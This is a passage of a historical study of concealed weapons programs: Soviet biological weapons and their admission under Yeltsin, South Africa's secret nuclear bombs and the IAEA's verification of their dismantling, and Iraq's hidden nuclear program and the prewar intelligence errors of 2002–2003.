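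The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to each other as well as to the world. In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership, without success, to close the program.

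In January 1991 American and British specialists visited Biopreparat sites for the first time and came away more suspicious than before. At one institute a laboratory worker told a British visitor about research on a virus that managers then denied having. Pasechnik had already told the visitors which places to see and what to ask, an advantage an ordinary inspection team would not have had. Even so, the Soviet government did not admit to the program.

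### Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's account

Russia admitted to the program after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the deaths there. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that American accusations about the program were correct. He banned the work in April. *Izvestiya*'s headline about the ban was "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived" (as translated in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*). In May Yeltsin said publicly that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause" of the outbreak.

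Kanatjan Alibekov moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He had been first deputy chief of Biopreparat since 1988, a more senior post than Pasechnik's, and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. In *Biohazard*, Alibek describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and the involvement of the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, dates outsiders' knowledge of the program's full size to the defections of 1989 and 1992.

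Evidence from former Biopreparat scientists was strongest on the laboratories where they had worked and weaker on military plans. Zilinskas notes that they learned about the uses of the weapons mainly from military colleagues, sometimes in casual conversation. Pasechnik's account of the program's origins included a memorandum to the Central Committee that he had never read and knew about only from friends.

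The most serious dispute is over whether the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles that could carry biological weapons. Davis, who had helped to debrief Pasechnik, wrote that such missiles were available before 1985, and Alibek has also described them. Leitenberg found no evidence for them and concluded that the Soviet military's biological weapons could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. Even a high-ranking defector could be wrong about this if the missile forces kept their own secrets. The two sides disagree about the program's extent, but both accept that its purpose was to make weapons.

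People and accidents revealed far more about this program than satellites did. Investigators could trace the victims of the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, could explain what his own staff were doing. Neither kind of warning was dependable, because the outbreak resulted from a maintenance failure, and Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, operated for about fifteen years before anyone as senior as Pasechnik defected.

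The admission did not open the whole program to outsiders. In September 1992 Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological sites, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996. Foreign aid programs helped convert many of the Biopreparat institutes to civilian work, and the Western specialists involved could see what was happening there, but the three main defense ministry laboratories remained closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government again maintained that the Soviet Union had conducted only defensive research.

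## South Africa's covert nuclear arsenal, 1974–1993

Like the Soviet Union, South Africa hid weapons work behind a civilian industry, but its program needed only about a thousand people, compared with tens of thousands in the Soviet program. By 1989, South Africa had built six atomic bombs and part of a seventh. The government then secretly dismantled the bombs before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them on 24 March 1993.

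Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority governed and the black majority could not vote. The country mined large amounts of uranium, and the United States had trained more than ninety South African scientists and supplied a research reactor, which the IAEA inspected. But South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Building a bomb did not breach the treaty, and inspectors had no general right to visit the country's other nuclear plants.

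### From mining explosives to weapons

On 20 July 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament that South African scientists had found a new way to enrich uranium, and he stressed its peaceful uses. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Power stations need only slightly enriched uranium, but the same process can be continued until the uranium is suitable for a bomb. According to a 1994 history of the program by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, too many people had learned of the enrichment project for the government to keep it secret. The government therefore announced the project but hid its purpose. South Africa began building a pilot plant, the Y-Plant, near Pretoria in 1971.

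That year the minister of mines allowed the Atomic Energy Board, the civilian nuclear agency, to study nuclear explosives for mining and construction. In 1974 Vorster approved the development of an explosive and an underground test site. Whether he was approving a weapon is still in dispute. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, collected several dates for the decision to build one:

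| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| US intelligence report of 1983 | 1973 |
| De Klerk, and IAEA safeguards officials | 1974 |
| Waldo Stumpf, head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, the Board's successor | 1977 |
| Armscor, the state arms company | October 1978 |

The dates conflict partly because the same device could be used for mining or as a weapon. Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer who examined the program for the IAEA, thinks in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that senior officials at the Board probably had military ambitions from early on. He also accepts that the mining explanation was credible, since the United States and the Soviet Union were exploring the same idea. Stumpf (1995) said that the work was officially peaceful until about 1977 but top secret from the start, because the enrichment project was sensitive and foreign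 opinion was turning against nuclear explosives for mining. His date is convenient for his agency, because it makes most of the Board's work on the bomb civilian.

### The shafts in the Kalahari

The Board drilled two test shafts, 385 and 216 meters deep, at the Vastrap military range in the Kalahari Desert. It made no attempt to conceal the equipment, according to *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton 1999), a study for the US Air Force. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite found the site. A second satellite had passed over it four more times by 6 August, and Moscow immediately told Washington.

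American intelligence soon confirmed the find. France, which had a contract to build South Africa's first nuclear power station, warned on 22 August of "grave consequences" for relations between the two countries. Six days later the *Washington Post* quoted an American official as "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing an atomic test. The South African government denied planning a test and abandoned the site.

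American analysts could measure the site well from satellite photographs. A 1978 intelligence report estimated that the second shaft was between 169 and 227 meters deep, a range that included the true figure. But the photographs could not show what the Board meant to put down the shaft. The governments that protested expected a nuclear explosion, while South African officials later said that they had planned only a rehearsal, using a device that contained no enriched uranium. The production record supports their account, because the Y-Plant produced its first small quantity of highly enriched uranium only in January 1978. The foreign governments were still right that South Africa was working toward a nuclear test, which the Board intended to carry out about a year after the rehearsal.

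Moscow may have had an earlier source than the satellite. Commodore Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said a Russian had told him that the superpowers discussed the program in 1976. In this account, the Soviets raised the possibility of a military strike on the Y-Plant and the Americans rejected it. The story is second-hand, but it would explain why the Soviets were searching a remote desert by satellite.

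The program continued after the protests stopped the test. The government blamed the scientists for poor security and gave the job of making bombs to Armscor, whose engineers were used to military secrecy. Discovery had a similar effect in Germany, where the navy continued its secret projects under more careful management after the Lohmann affair.

### Armscor's "Workshop"

Armscor took over the program in 1979, while the atomic energy agency continued to supply uranium and theoretical advice. The company built its bomb factory, known as Circle, deep inside its test ground for military vehicles. A sign at the turn-off read "Workshop". An embankment hid the building from a nearby road, and its managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof in case foreign intelligence noticed it. Trucks took uranium scrap back to the atomic energy agency at night.

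Circle employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, only 20 of whom assembled bombs. By 1989 it had about 300. Barletta and Ellington estimate that the whole program involved about 400 people at its height.

Stumpf put the program's total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million, over ten years. Armscor's yearly operating budget for the bombs rose from about 10 million rand to between 20 and 25 million, so well over half the total must have gone elsewhere, presumably mostly to enrichment. If so, the most expensive part of the program had the best cover, because the Y-Plant also made fuel for the research reactor.

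Questions from Circle's designers nearly exposed its secret work. The designers kept consulting explosives specialists at Somchem, another Armscor plant, and two of the specialists worked out what kind of weapon Circle was designing. According to Kelley, the two began to speculate about it publicly. The government then told Somchem's staff about the program and used the Official Secrets Act to silence them.

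Stumpf described production as orderly, at slightly less than one bomb a year after 1982. But a trial in about 1982 exposed a serious safety fault, and Kelley found that Armscor completed no usable bomb until 1988. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first fully approved bomb to August 1987. If either date is right, a foreign analyst who estimated the arsenal from uranium production before then would have counted several usable bombs when South Africa had none.

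### Money the auditor could not follow

South Africa's *Defence Special Account Act, 1974* set up an account for "special defence activities and purchases". Parliament voted money into it, and the defense minister chose what to buy, with the finance minister's approval. Unspent money stayed in the account at the end of the year. The two ministers also decided how far the Auditor-General could examine the account, and he had to accept the defense minister's certificate for any payment. The CIA's director had held a similar power to certify secret spending since 1949.

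This account probably paid for Armscor's share of the bomb program, though that is inferred from its purpose, not from a published ledger. The act took effect in March 1974, the year Vorster approved the explosive. The timing may be a coincidence, since the account replaced one dating from 1952.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the official inquiry into abuses under apartheid, reported in its *TRC Final Report* that the Auditor-General did not audit secret services until 1979, when parliament required it because of a scandal over government information work. Even then, the most sensitive parts of the Special Defence Account had no outside audit for three financial years.

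In 1981 the Auditor-General hired a retired general to certify the account on his behalf without telling him what the projects were, whereas Saemisch, in Weimar Germany, had at least known which secret payments he was approving. Officials realized that the arrangement with the general was probably unlawful, and a 1986 agreement gave a few selected auditors access to the financial files and later to most of the operational ones. Some of these auditors may have seen evidence of the bombs, but the Commission did not investigate the nuclear program, so its report does not show whether they did.

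The Commission might not have been able to settle the matter anyway. In February 1994, two months before the first democratic election, a government intelligence committee decided to return the audit papers on secret funds to the departments concerned. Several departments later disposed of theirs. When the Commission asked about secret spending between 1960 and 1994, the Auditor-General said he could not give an audit opinion.

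### Who knew

Vorster knew about the program, as did P. W. Botha, who approved the nuclear strategy as defense minister in 1978 and became prime minister that year. Successive ministers of mines were responsible for the atomic energy agency. At Circle, workers could take both halves of a bomb out of the vault at the same time only after the head of government and three senior ministers had each entered part of a code. This protected against unauthorized use, and it also meant that at least four members of the government knew about the bombs at any given time. De Klerk has said he learned of them in the early 1980s as the minister responsible for energy.

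Vorster told Parliament in April 1975 that the Y-Plant, a uranium enrichment plant, had started work, but the government did not officially tell it about the bombs until 1993. There is no known South African equivalent of the briefings that Stimson gave to the leaders of both American parties in 1944.

Through a corruption case, a judge learned more about South Africa's nuclear dealings than most members of parliament knew. In 1987 prosecutors charged Johann Blaauw, a retired air force brigadier, with trying to extort mining concessions from Fanie Botha, a former minister of mines. The court heard the case in secret and acquitted him in 1989. Its judgment, published in the Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994), describes nuclear deals that Blaauw arranged with Israel in the 1970s. South Africa sold Israel uranium oxide and bought 30 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen that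 can increase the power of a nuclear explosion. Vorster and his intelligence chief, Hendrik van den Bergh, approved the first uranium sale over the objections of Piet Koornhof, the minister of mines at the time. Fanie Botha then replaced Koornhof.

De Klerk had told parliament that South Africa never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, never supplied them to one, and never cooperated with another country on such weapons. His office replied to the newspaper reports that tritium had commercial uses and that the South African bombs did not contain it. That may be true, but it does not explain the uranium oxide. The first full official statement to parliament about the program was therefore misleading on at least one important point.

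### The double flash

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a very brief flash of light and then a longer one. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect such explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. If the source was nuclear, it had the force of 2,000 to 4,000 tons of TNT. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel.

A panel of scientists from outside the government, appointed by President Jimmy Carter, concluded in 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", but did not rule one out. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Naval Research Laboratory and Los Alamos thought the data did indicate an explosion. Kelley notes strong political pressure at the time to conclude that nothing nuclear had happened. He points to later analyses, including work on underwater sound, that contradict the panel, and says most outside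 experts now believe Israel carried out a test. As of 2020 the official American position had not changed.

A South African bomb is very unlikely to have been the cause. The Y-Plant had not produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb by September, and the Board did not load its first device until November. The IAEA's later analysis of the plant's records supported this. Stumpf also said that South African monitoring stations had measured no fallout, and denied that his country had been involved with anyone else.

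That last denial is harder to test. When inspectors asked about the flash in 1993, senior officials repeatedly answered that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons program. That answer would be true even if South Africa had lent Israel a port. In private, officials went further and said South Africa had conducted no test. Gerhardt claimed in 1994 that the flash came from a joint Israeli and South African test, but said he had heard this through unofficial channels.

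### How big a secret it was

In a preface to Kelley's study, Dan Smith, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote that the program was not "a very big secret", because most analysts in the 1980s assumed it existed. Kelley similarly calls the program "nominally secret".

Outsiders had good reasons to suspect a bomb. They knew about the Kalahari shafts, and South Africa refused to let inspectors into the Y-Plant. According to Horton, visitors in the 1970s found the Board's scientists proud of their research and willing to discuss it privately. After other countries imposed sanctions, South Africa bought machine tools and furnaces through clandestine networks in Europe and the United States. These purchases were weaker evidence because most of the goods had ordinary industrial uses and were not on nuclear export control lists.

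The government also wanted foreign powers to be unsure. Under the strategy adopted in 1978, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened South African territory, it would privately tell the United States about the bomb, hoping Washington would intervene. If that failed, it would announce the bomb publicly or test one underground. Suspicion therefore helped the government, as long as nobody could prove the program existed.

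South Africa hid the extent of its nuclear program much better than the program's existence. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Circle was "essentially invisible" to foreign intelligence and that no outsider knew when the Y-Plant began making highly enriched uranium or how much it had made. Analysts who correctly assumed that South Africa was building bombs still did not know how many it had, where they were, or whether they worked. Without clear evidence, foreign governments also had less to use against Pretoria. Smith's judgment therefore fairly describes what specialists suspected, but it understates how much they and South Africa's own parliament did not know.

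### Dismantling in secret

When de Klerk became president in September 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to ending South Africa's isolation. On 26 February 1990 he gave a written order to destroy them. Some American and British officials thought he also wanted to avoid leaving them to a black government, according to South African History Online, though most people involved in the decision denied it.

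The work began in July 1990 and was as secret as the program itself. At first, soldiers guarded the road when trucks carried the uranium away at night, but local people noticed and one demanded an explanation. Armscor withdrew the soldiers, and later shipments attracted less attention. At Circle, workers tore out the walls and concrete floor of the uranium workshop to remove radioactive traces, so that the government could plausibly deny that the program had ever existed.

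South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and had returned the last of the uranium to its atomic energy agency by 6 September. The treaty did not require a new member to disclose weapons it no longer had. The government considered announcing them but decided against it, partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq.

South Africa had to declare its uranium, and the size of the stock pointed to a weapons program. IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991 and found hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, much more than the research reactor needed. Western intelligence agencies also told them about Building 5000, an abandoned site where the Board had tested its bomb design. The IAEA kept its suspicions confidential, but details soon leaked to the press. The African National Congress (ANC), the main party opposed to apartheid, began to accuse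 the government of hiding weapons material.

South Africa gave up its bombs voluntarily, but it admitted to them under pressure. The day after de Klerk's speech, the CIA judged in *South Africa* (1993) that press reports and outside scrutiny had "probably forced" his hand. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, Demetrius Perricos, one of the senior inspectors, recalled that the speech relieved him because the IAEA would otherwise have had to reveal the program itself.

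By then officials had shredded most of the secret papers, an estimated 12,000 documents in all. Barletta and Ellington report that officials destroyed the last records of policy decisions on the day of the speech. To explain the destruction, a former insider argues in a book reviewed on Litera's *The Bomb* that South Africa, as an NPT member, had a duty not to pass on bomb designs. That duty is a poor reason for destroying the minutes of policy meetings, though it is a good one for destroying blueprints.

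### Reconstructing the uranium

The inspectors needed to know whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium or kept some back. The usual method is to check that the uranium-235 going into a plant equals the amount coming out:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

This did not work for the Y-Plant. The waste held far more uranium-235 than the product did, in more than 270 cylinders whose contents nobody had measured accurately. If the waste contained 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235, for example, a 3 percent error would be 60 kilograms, more than enough for one bomb. When the IAEA tried the calculation in 1992, it found an apparent discrepancy that could have come from poor accounting or from hidden material.

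The inspectors instead estimated how much the plant could have produced in its lifetime.

1. They obtained detailed operating records covering 15 years. South African rules had required staff to discard these, but the staff had kept them.
2. They checked that the records were genuine. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated samples of the paper and ink and agreed on the results. The inspector in charge of the estimate also noticed personal habits in the record-keeping that he thought nobody could have faked.
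3. They worked through the plant's history with hand calculators, allowing for shutdowns and losses. The plant had stopped in August 1979 after a chemical reaction in its gas, for example, and produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Former staff explained what had gone wrong and how they had tried to fix it.
4. The inspector gave his estimate before he knew how much South Africa had declared, so the official figure could not influence him.

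In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made. According to VERTIC (2021), a British organization that studies treaty verification, this remains the only practical attempt to verify how much uranium an enrichment program produced outside safeguards. It succeeded because the government cooperated and the staff had kept records that the rules required them to discard, which a government that wanted to keep a bomb could have destroyed.

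Inspectors could also confirm that the weapons no longer existed. Armscor had kept numbered components from each bomb and a record of how it was built. Perricos and a colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault matching the components to the records. Truckloads of these records were then burned in the desert as the inspectors watched, to keep the designs from spreading.

South Africa had agreed to the visits on condition that the inspectors did not ask about foreign suppliers or about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs. It was otherwise unusually open, but there were lapses. At the Kalahari site, officials first said a shed over one of the shafts was a garage, and they had put a stand for draining engine oil over the opening. At Somchem, a publicity film showed a process that can also be used to make parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by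 a different method from the Y-Plant's. When the inspectors asked to see the workshop, the managers refused. Kelley later learned that South Africa had had a promising centrifuge program, and its equipment and papers have since disappeared.

The uranium records also could not show why politicians made their decisions. The archivist Verne Harris, writing on ZNetwork, listed ten questions that officials had not answered, including when the government decided to acquire nuclear weapons and whether foreign governments knew about the technology it bought abroad. He noted that South Africa's disclosures to the IAEA were never published, so outsiders cannot judge how much uncertainty remained in the inspectors' estimate.

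The IAEA can no longer check much of the work. It kept the detailed records of the 1993 visits in its own offices and did not share them with member states, so no official copies existed elsewhere. When staff looked for the records in 2004, after several office moves, they found almost nothing. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

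## Iraq's hidden nuclear program and the weapons that were not there, 1981–2003

Foreign intelligence services made opposite mistakes about Iraq within twelve years. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they underestimated a nuclear weapons program that employed thousands of people. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because their services believed that the program had revived and that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. The nuclear program had in fact ended in 1991, and the chemical and biological stockpiles no longer existed. The services' embarrassment over their earlier mistake helps explain the later one.

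Unlike South Africa, which built its bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted safeguards. IAEA inspectors were therefore visiting its main nuclear site while its scientists worked there in secret.

### A program beside the inspected reactors

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led much of the Iraqi program, later told inspectors that the raid had prompted the decision to enrich uranium in secret. The raid may have changed Iraq's method more than its aim. *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Hamza, 1998) reports that a plan Hamza himself had written for the government in the early 1970s already depended on deception.

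The best-known estimate of the program's size comes from *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Davis, an American physicist who served on two of the postwar inspection teams, and Kay, who led three. They estimated that the program had 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and valued its equipment and labor between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion. These early figures are rough, and other estimates are lower. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* puts the combined staff of the atomic energy commission and the weapons project at about 7,000, and Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, put the cost of enrichment at more than $1 billion. Even by the lower figures, the program was much larger than South Africa's.

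In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 official American inquiry. Davis and Kay thought that a single factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Their estimate assumed the factory would work as planned, but Albright found it was at least a year behind schedule.

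### Why inspectors and intelligence services missed it

The IAEA's rules covered declared nuclear material, not whole sites. Its inspectors checked the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi engineers built several generations of enrichment equipment in other buildings there. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere but had never done so. No member state had asked for one in Iraq, and the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

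Even the declared material was not entirely secure. Iraqi scientists put fuel into a model fuel bundle meant only for display and irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied reactor to make about 3 grams of plutonium. This was far too little for a bomb, but it showed that the scientists could cheat under inspection.

Iraq had also chosen electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), an enrichment method that hardly anyone was looking for. EMIS uses a powerful magnet to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 bends slightly more than the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The Manhattan Project used this method at Oak Ridge, but it needed huge amounts of electricity and labor, and Western specialists regarded it as obsolete. The United States had declassified much of the technology.

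An Iraqi study in 1981 reached a different conclusion. According to Albright, it favored EMIS because open publications described the method well, the main equipment was on no export control list, and a failure in one machine would not stop the others. Iraq had cheap electricity, and modern computer controls kept the machines running more of the time. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider EMIS a major intelligence error, which outside experts shared. Some of those experts still found Iraq's use of EMIS hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the equipment.

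The main EMIS plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had a central hall measuring about 80 by 120 meters, too large to hide from satellites. Iraq hid the plant's purpose instead, building it without a security fence or visible power supply so that it seemed unimportant in photographs. The plant stood inside a large military zone that was already closed to outsiders, and its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. Tucker, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq, writes in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) that Iraqi officials had a good idea of what American satellites could see because Washington had shared satellite pictures with them during their war with Iran in the 1980s.

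Iraq disguised much of its buying as ordinary industrial purchases and called the weapons project Petrochemical Project 3. The state electricity company ordered the iron cores for the giant magnets from a European foundry as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them to final shape. NTI lists ten major nuclear sites and more than twenty supporting factories, so an outsider who noticed one purchase or one building would have seen only a small part of the program.

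Industrial cover explains less of the failure over centrifuges, the other main enrichment method Iraq pursued. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Iraq bought export-controlled special steel and precision machines, some with fittings made specifically for centrifuge parts. German engineers supplied designs and help. Western governments knew that Iraq was working on centrifuges but not how far the work had gone. Davis and Kay suggest that politics also played a part, since Washington favored Iraq against Iran and many IAEA members resented Israel's attack on Osirak.

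### The discovery, 1991–1995

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part with help from the new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which handled the rest. Inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice. Iraq omitted the secret enrichment program from its first declaration, in April 1991.

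Tarmiya had already drawn attention by accident during the war, when an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, which convinced American planners that the site mattered. They had it destroyed, along with an identical complex at Ash Sharqat in the north, but still did not know what either was for. The first inspectors to visit Tarmiya, in the spring of 1991, could rule out centrifuges and missiles. Iraqi officials told inspectors that it was a testing station for high-voltage transformers.

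While the first inspection team was in Iraq, an electrical engineer defected and said he had worked on a huge EMIS project. His account explained the power supply at Tarmiya. It also showed that the large saucer-shaped objects American analysts had been unable to identify in photographs were parts of the magnets.

Inspectors then had to find one of the objects, which foreign intelligence had observed Iraqi crews burying, digging up and moving around on trucks. On 23 June inspectors tracked equipment to a military base at Abu Ghraib, but guards kept them out for three days, and by then the base was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a military base at Fallujah. Guards stopped them at the gate but let a few climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove around the base and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men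 fired at them.

The photographs forced Iraq into a partial confession. In a letter of 7 July, the Iraqi foreign minister admitted to enriching uranium by several methods but called the program peaceful, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the later war. Tucker calls this pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials worked out what the inspectors already knew, admitted that much, and declared each new account complete.

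Documents revealed that the program's purpose was to build a bomb. In September 1991 Kay led 45 people to Baghdad to look for the program's records, using intelligence about where they were. On 23 September they found reports on the design of a nuclear weapon. The next day they found the weapons project's personnel and purchasing files in buildings across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in a parking lot for four days, and team members read some of the papers to their headquarters by telephone while they were there. The documents also linked the project to Al Atheer, a site that inspectors had already visited but whose purpose they had been unable to prove. Iraq then admitted that Al Atheer was a weapons site.

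The biological program took longer to expose. Iraqi officials said that only ten scientists had worked on it, all on defensive research. UNSCOM noticed that this left no middle managers between the leaders and the technicians, and eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. Foreign suppliers reported that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of material for growing bacteria, and inspectors could not account for 17 tons of it. Iraqi officials said the missing material had gone to four clinics that had since burned down. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and the imports had come in large drums rather than the small packets hospitals would normally have bought.

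In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein and former head of military industry, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to reveal everything, so they gave inspectors more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tons of special steel, and enough carbon fiber for over a thousand centrifuges. They also admitted to a crash program, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to make a single bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting. Kamel also told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but that claim received much less attention.

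### Looking beyond declared sites

The IAEA began to change its methods soon after the discoveries in Iraq. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that it could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency started accepting intelligence from member states. In February 1993 it used this authority to demand access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, based partly on American satellite photographs. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

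In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that each country could sign. It requires governments to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that detect tiny particles of enriched uranium, a technique that had worked in Iraq.

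These powers would probably have exposed the work at Tuwaitha, where the secret laboratories shared a site with the declared reactors. Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because inspectors would have needed a reason to choose it from thousands of industrial buildings. The protocol is also voluntary. About 140 countries apply it, but a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

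### Empty buildings

Surprise inspections in Iraq were productive at first. Tucker writes that after 1992 inspectors repeatedly raided places where intelligence services expected to find missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or nuclear material, and found nothing. He blamed Iraqi counterintelligence, with good reason. Iraqi agents had bugged hotel rooms and offices and tapped telephones. Kamel reportedly recognized the interpreter at his meeting with the head of UNSCOM in Jordan as one of his own spies.

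But an empty building can also mean that there was nothing to hide. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* recounts that in the summer of 1991 Saddam ordered most of the banned weapons destroyed, without keeping the records that would have proved it. Iraq still hid documents and equipment, and it kept a biological weapons plant until UNSCOM blew it up in 1996. Some raids therefore failed because Iraq had been warned and others because the weapons no longer existed, and inspectors who found a building empty could not tell which.

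By 1998 some accounts of hidden weapons had become very hard to disprove. The Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1998), a report of a policy talk, describes intelligence that Iraq was hiding every part of three nuclear weapons except the uranium or plutonium. The intelligence included the names of the officers responsible and the type of trucks they used. According to the talk, Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so a late inspection might find nothing. A failed search would therefore have been consistent with the account. Postwar investigators found no evidence to support it.

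Albright and Hamza observed the same year that finding no evidence of activity does not prove there is none. Inspectors cannot find every small laboratory. But the two also acknowledged that little evidence of secret nuclear work had emerged since 1995. They inferred that work continued mainly from the nature of the regime, the scientists it had kept together and its persistent concealment.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. A CIA review group later found that the prewar analysis had relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left and on long-held, untested assumptions. In 1997, the agencies had estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but admitted they could not tell whether that period had begun.

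### The aluminum tubes

In October 2002 most American agencies judged, with only "moderate confidence", that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left alone. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempts to import high-strength aluminum tubes. Jordan had seized one shipment in 2001. Export rules restricted such tubes because they could serve as the spinning part of a centrifuge.

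Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. It had been copying an Italian rocket 81 millimeters wide since the 1980s, and in 1996 it had declared to inspectors rockets with tubes of the same dimensions and material. According to the WMD Commission, analysts who believed in the nuclear explanation concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and set aside evidence that they suited rockets better. They described the rocket explanation as a cover story, and so treated evidence against their theory as support for it. Specialists at the US Department of Energy, which had the most experience with centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for rockets.

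The tubes did have some odd features. Iraq wanted very precise dimensions, a protective coating and careful packing, all of which seemed excessive for a cheap rocket, and senior officials took a close interest in them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team sent to find the weapons, investigated each of these points. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a volume of the 2004 report often named after the team's second leader, Charles Duelfer, gives plausible explanations:

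- **Precision.** The rockets were inaccurate. In 2000 a committee of 17 tightened the specifications so that the rockets would differ less in weight and fly more consistently.
- **Coating and packing.** Uncoated tubes bought from Germany in the 1980s had corroded while stacked outdoors. The head of military industry saw them in 1998 and was reportedly angry, so his staff took care to prevent it from happening again.
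- **Senior interest.** The army already had launchers for the rocket, and the same official was under pressure to supply ammunition for them.

Some details still did not fit. When Iraq failed to import enough tubes, it made its own to a looser standard:

| Tubes | Permitted outer diameter |
|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0 to 81.4 mm |
| German imports, late 1980s | 80.8 to 81.2 mm |
| Imports sought after 2000 | 80.9 to 81.0 mm |
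| Made in Iraq, 2003 | 80.9 to 81.2 mm |

Rockets with the homemade tubes passed flight tests at the end of 2002, and the army accepted them in January 2003. Iraq had apparently never needed the precision that made foreign analysts suspicious, and the Iraq Survey Group blamed bureaucratic momentum for the requirement. Several engineers had not wanted to build the rocket, since Iraq had others that covered the same range with fewer problems, but they were unwilling to contradict their superiors. An analyst who assumed that governments buy only what they need would have reached the wrong conclusion.

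Most of these explanations came from former officials who had reasons to deny a nuclear purpose. They are still convincing because the group also had technical drawings from before 2000 and found no sign of a centrifuge designed around such a tube. The former head of the centrifuge program said that adapting the old design to a tube of that size would have been a completely different task, which nobody in Iraq could have done.

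### From the estimate to the war

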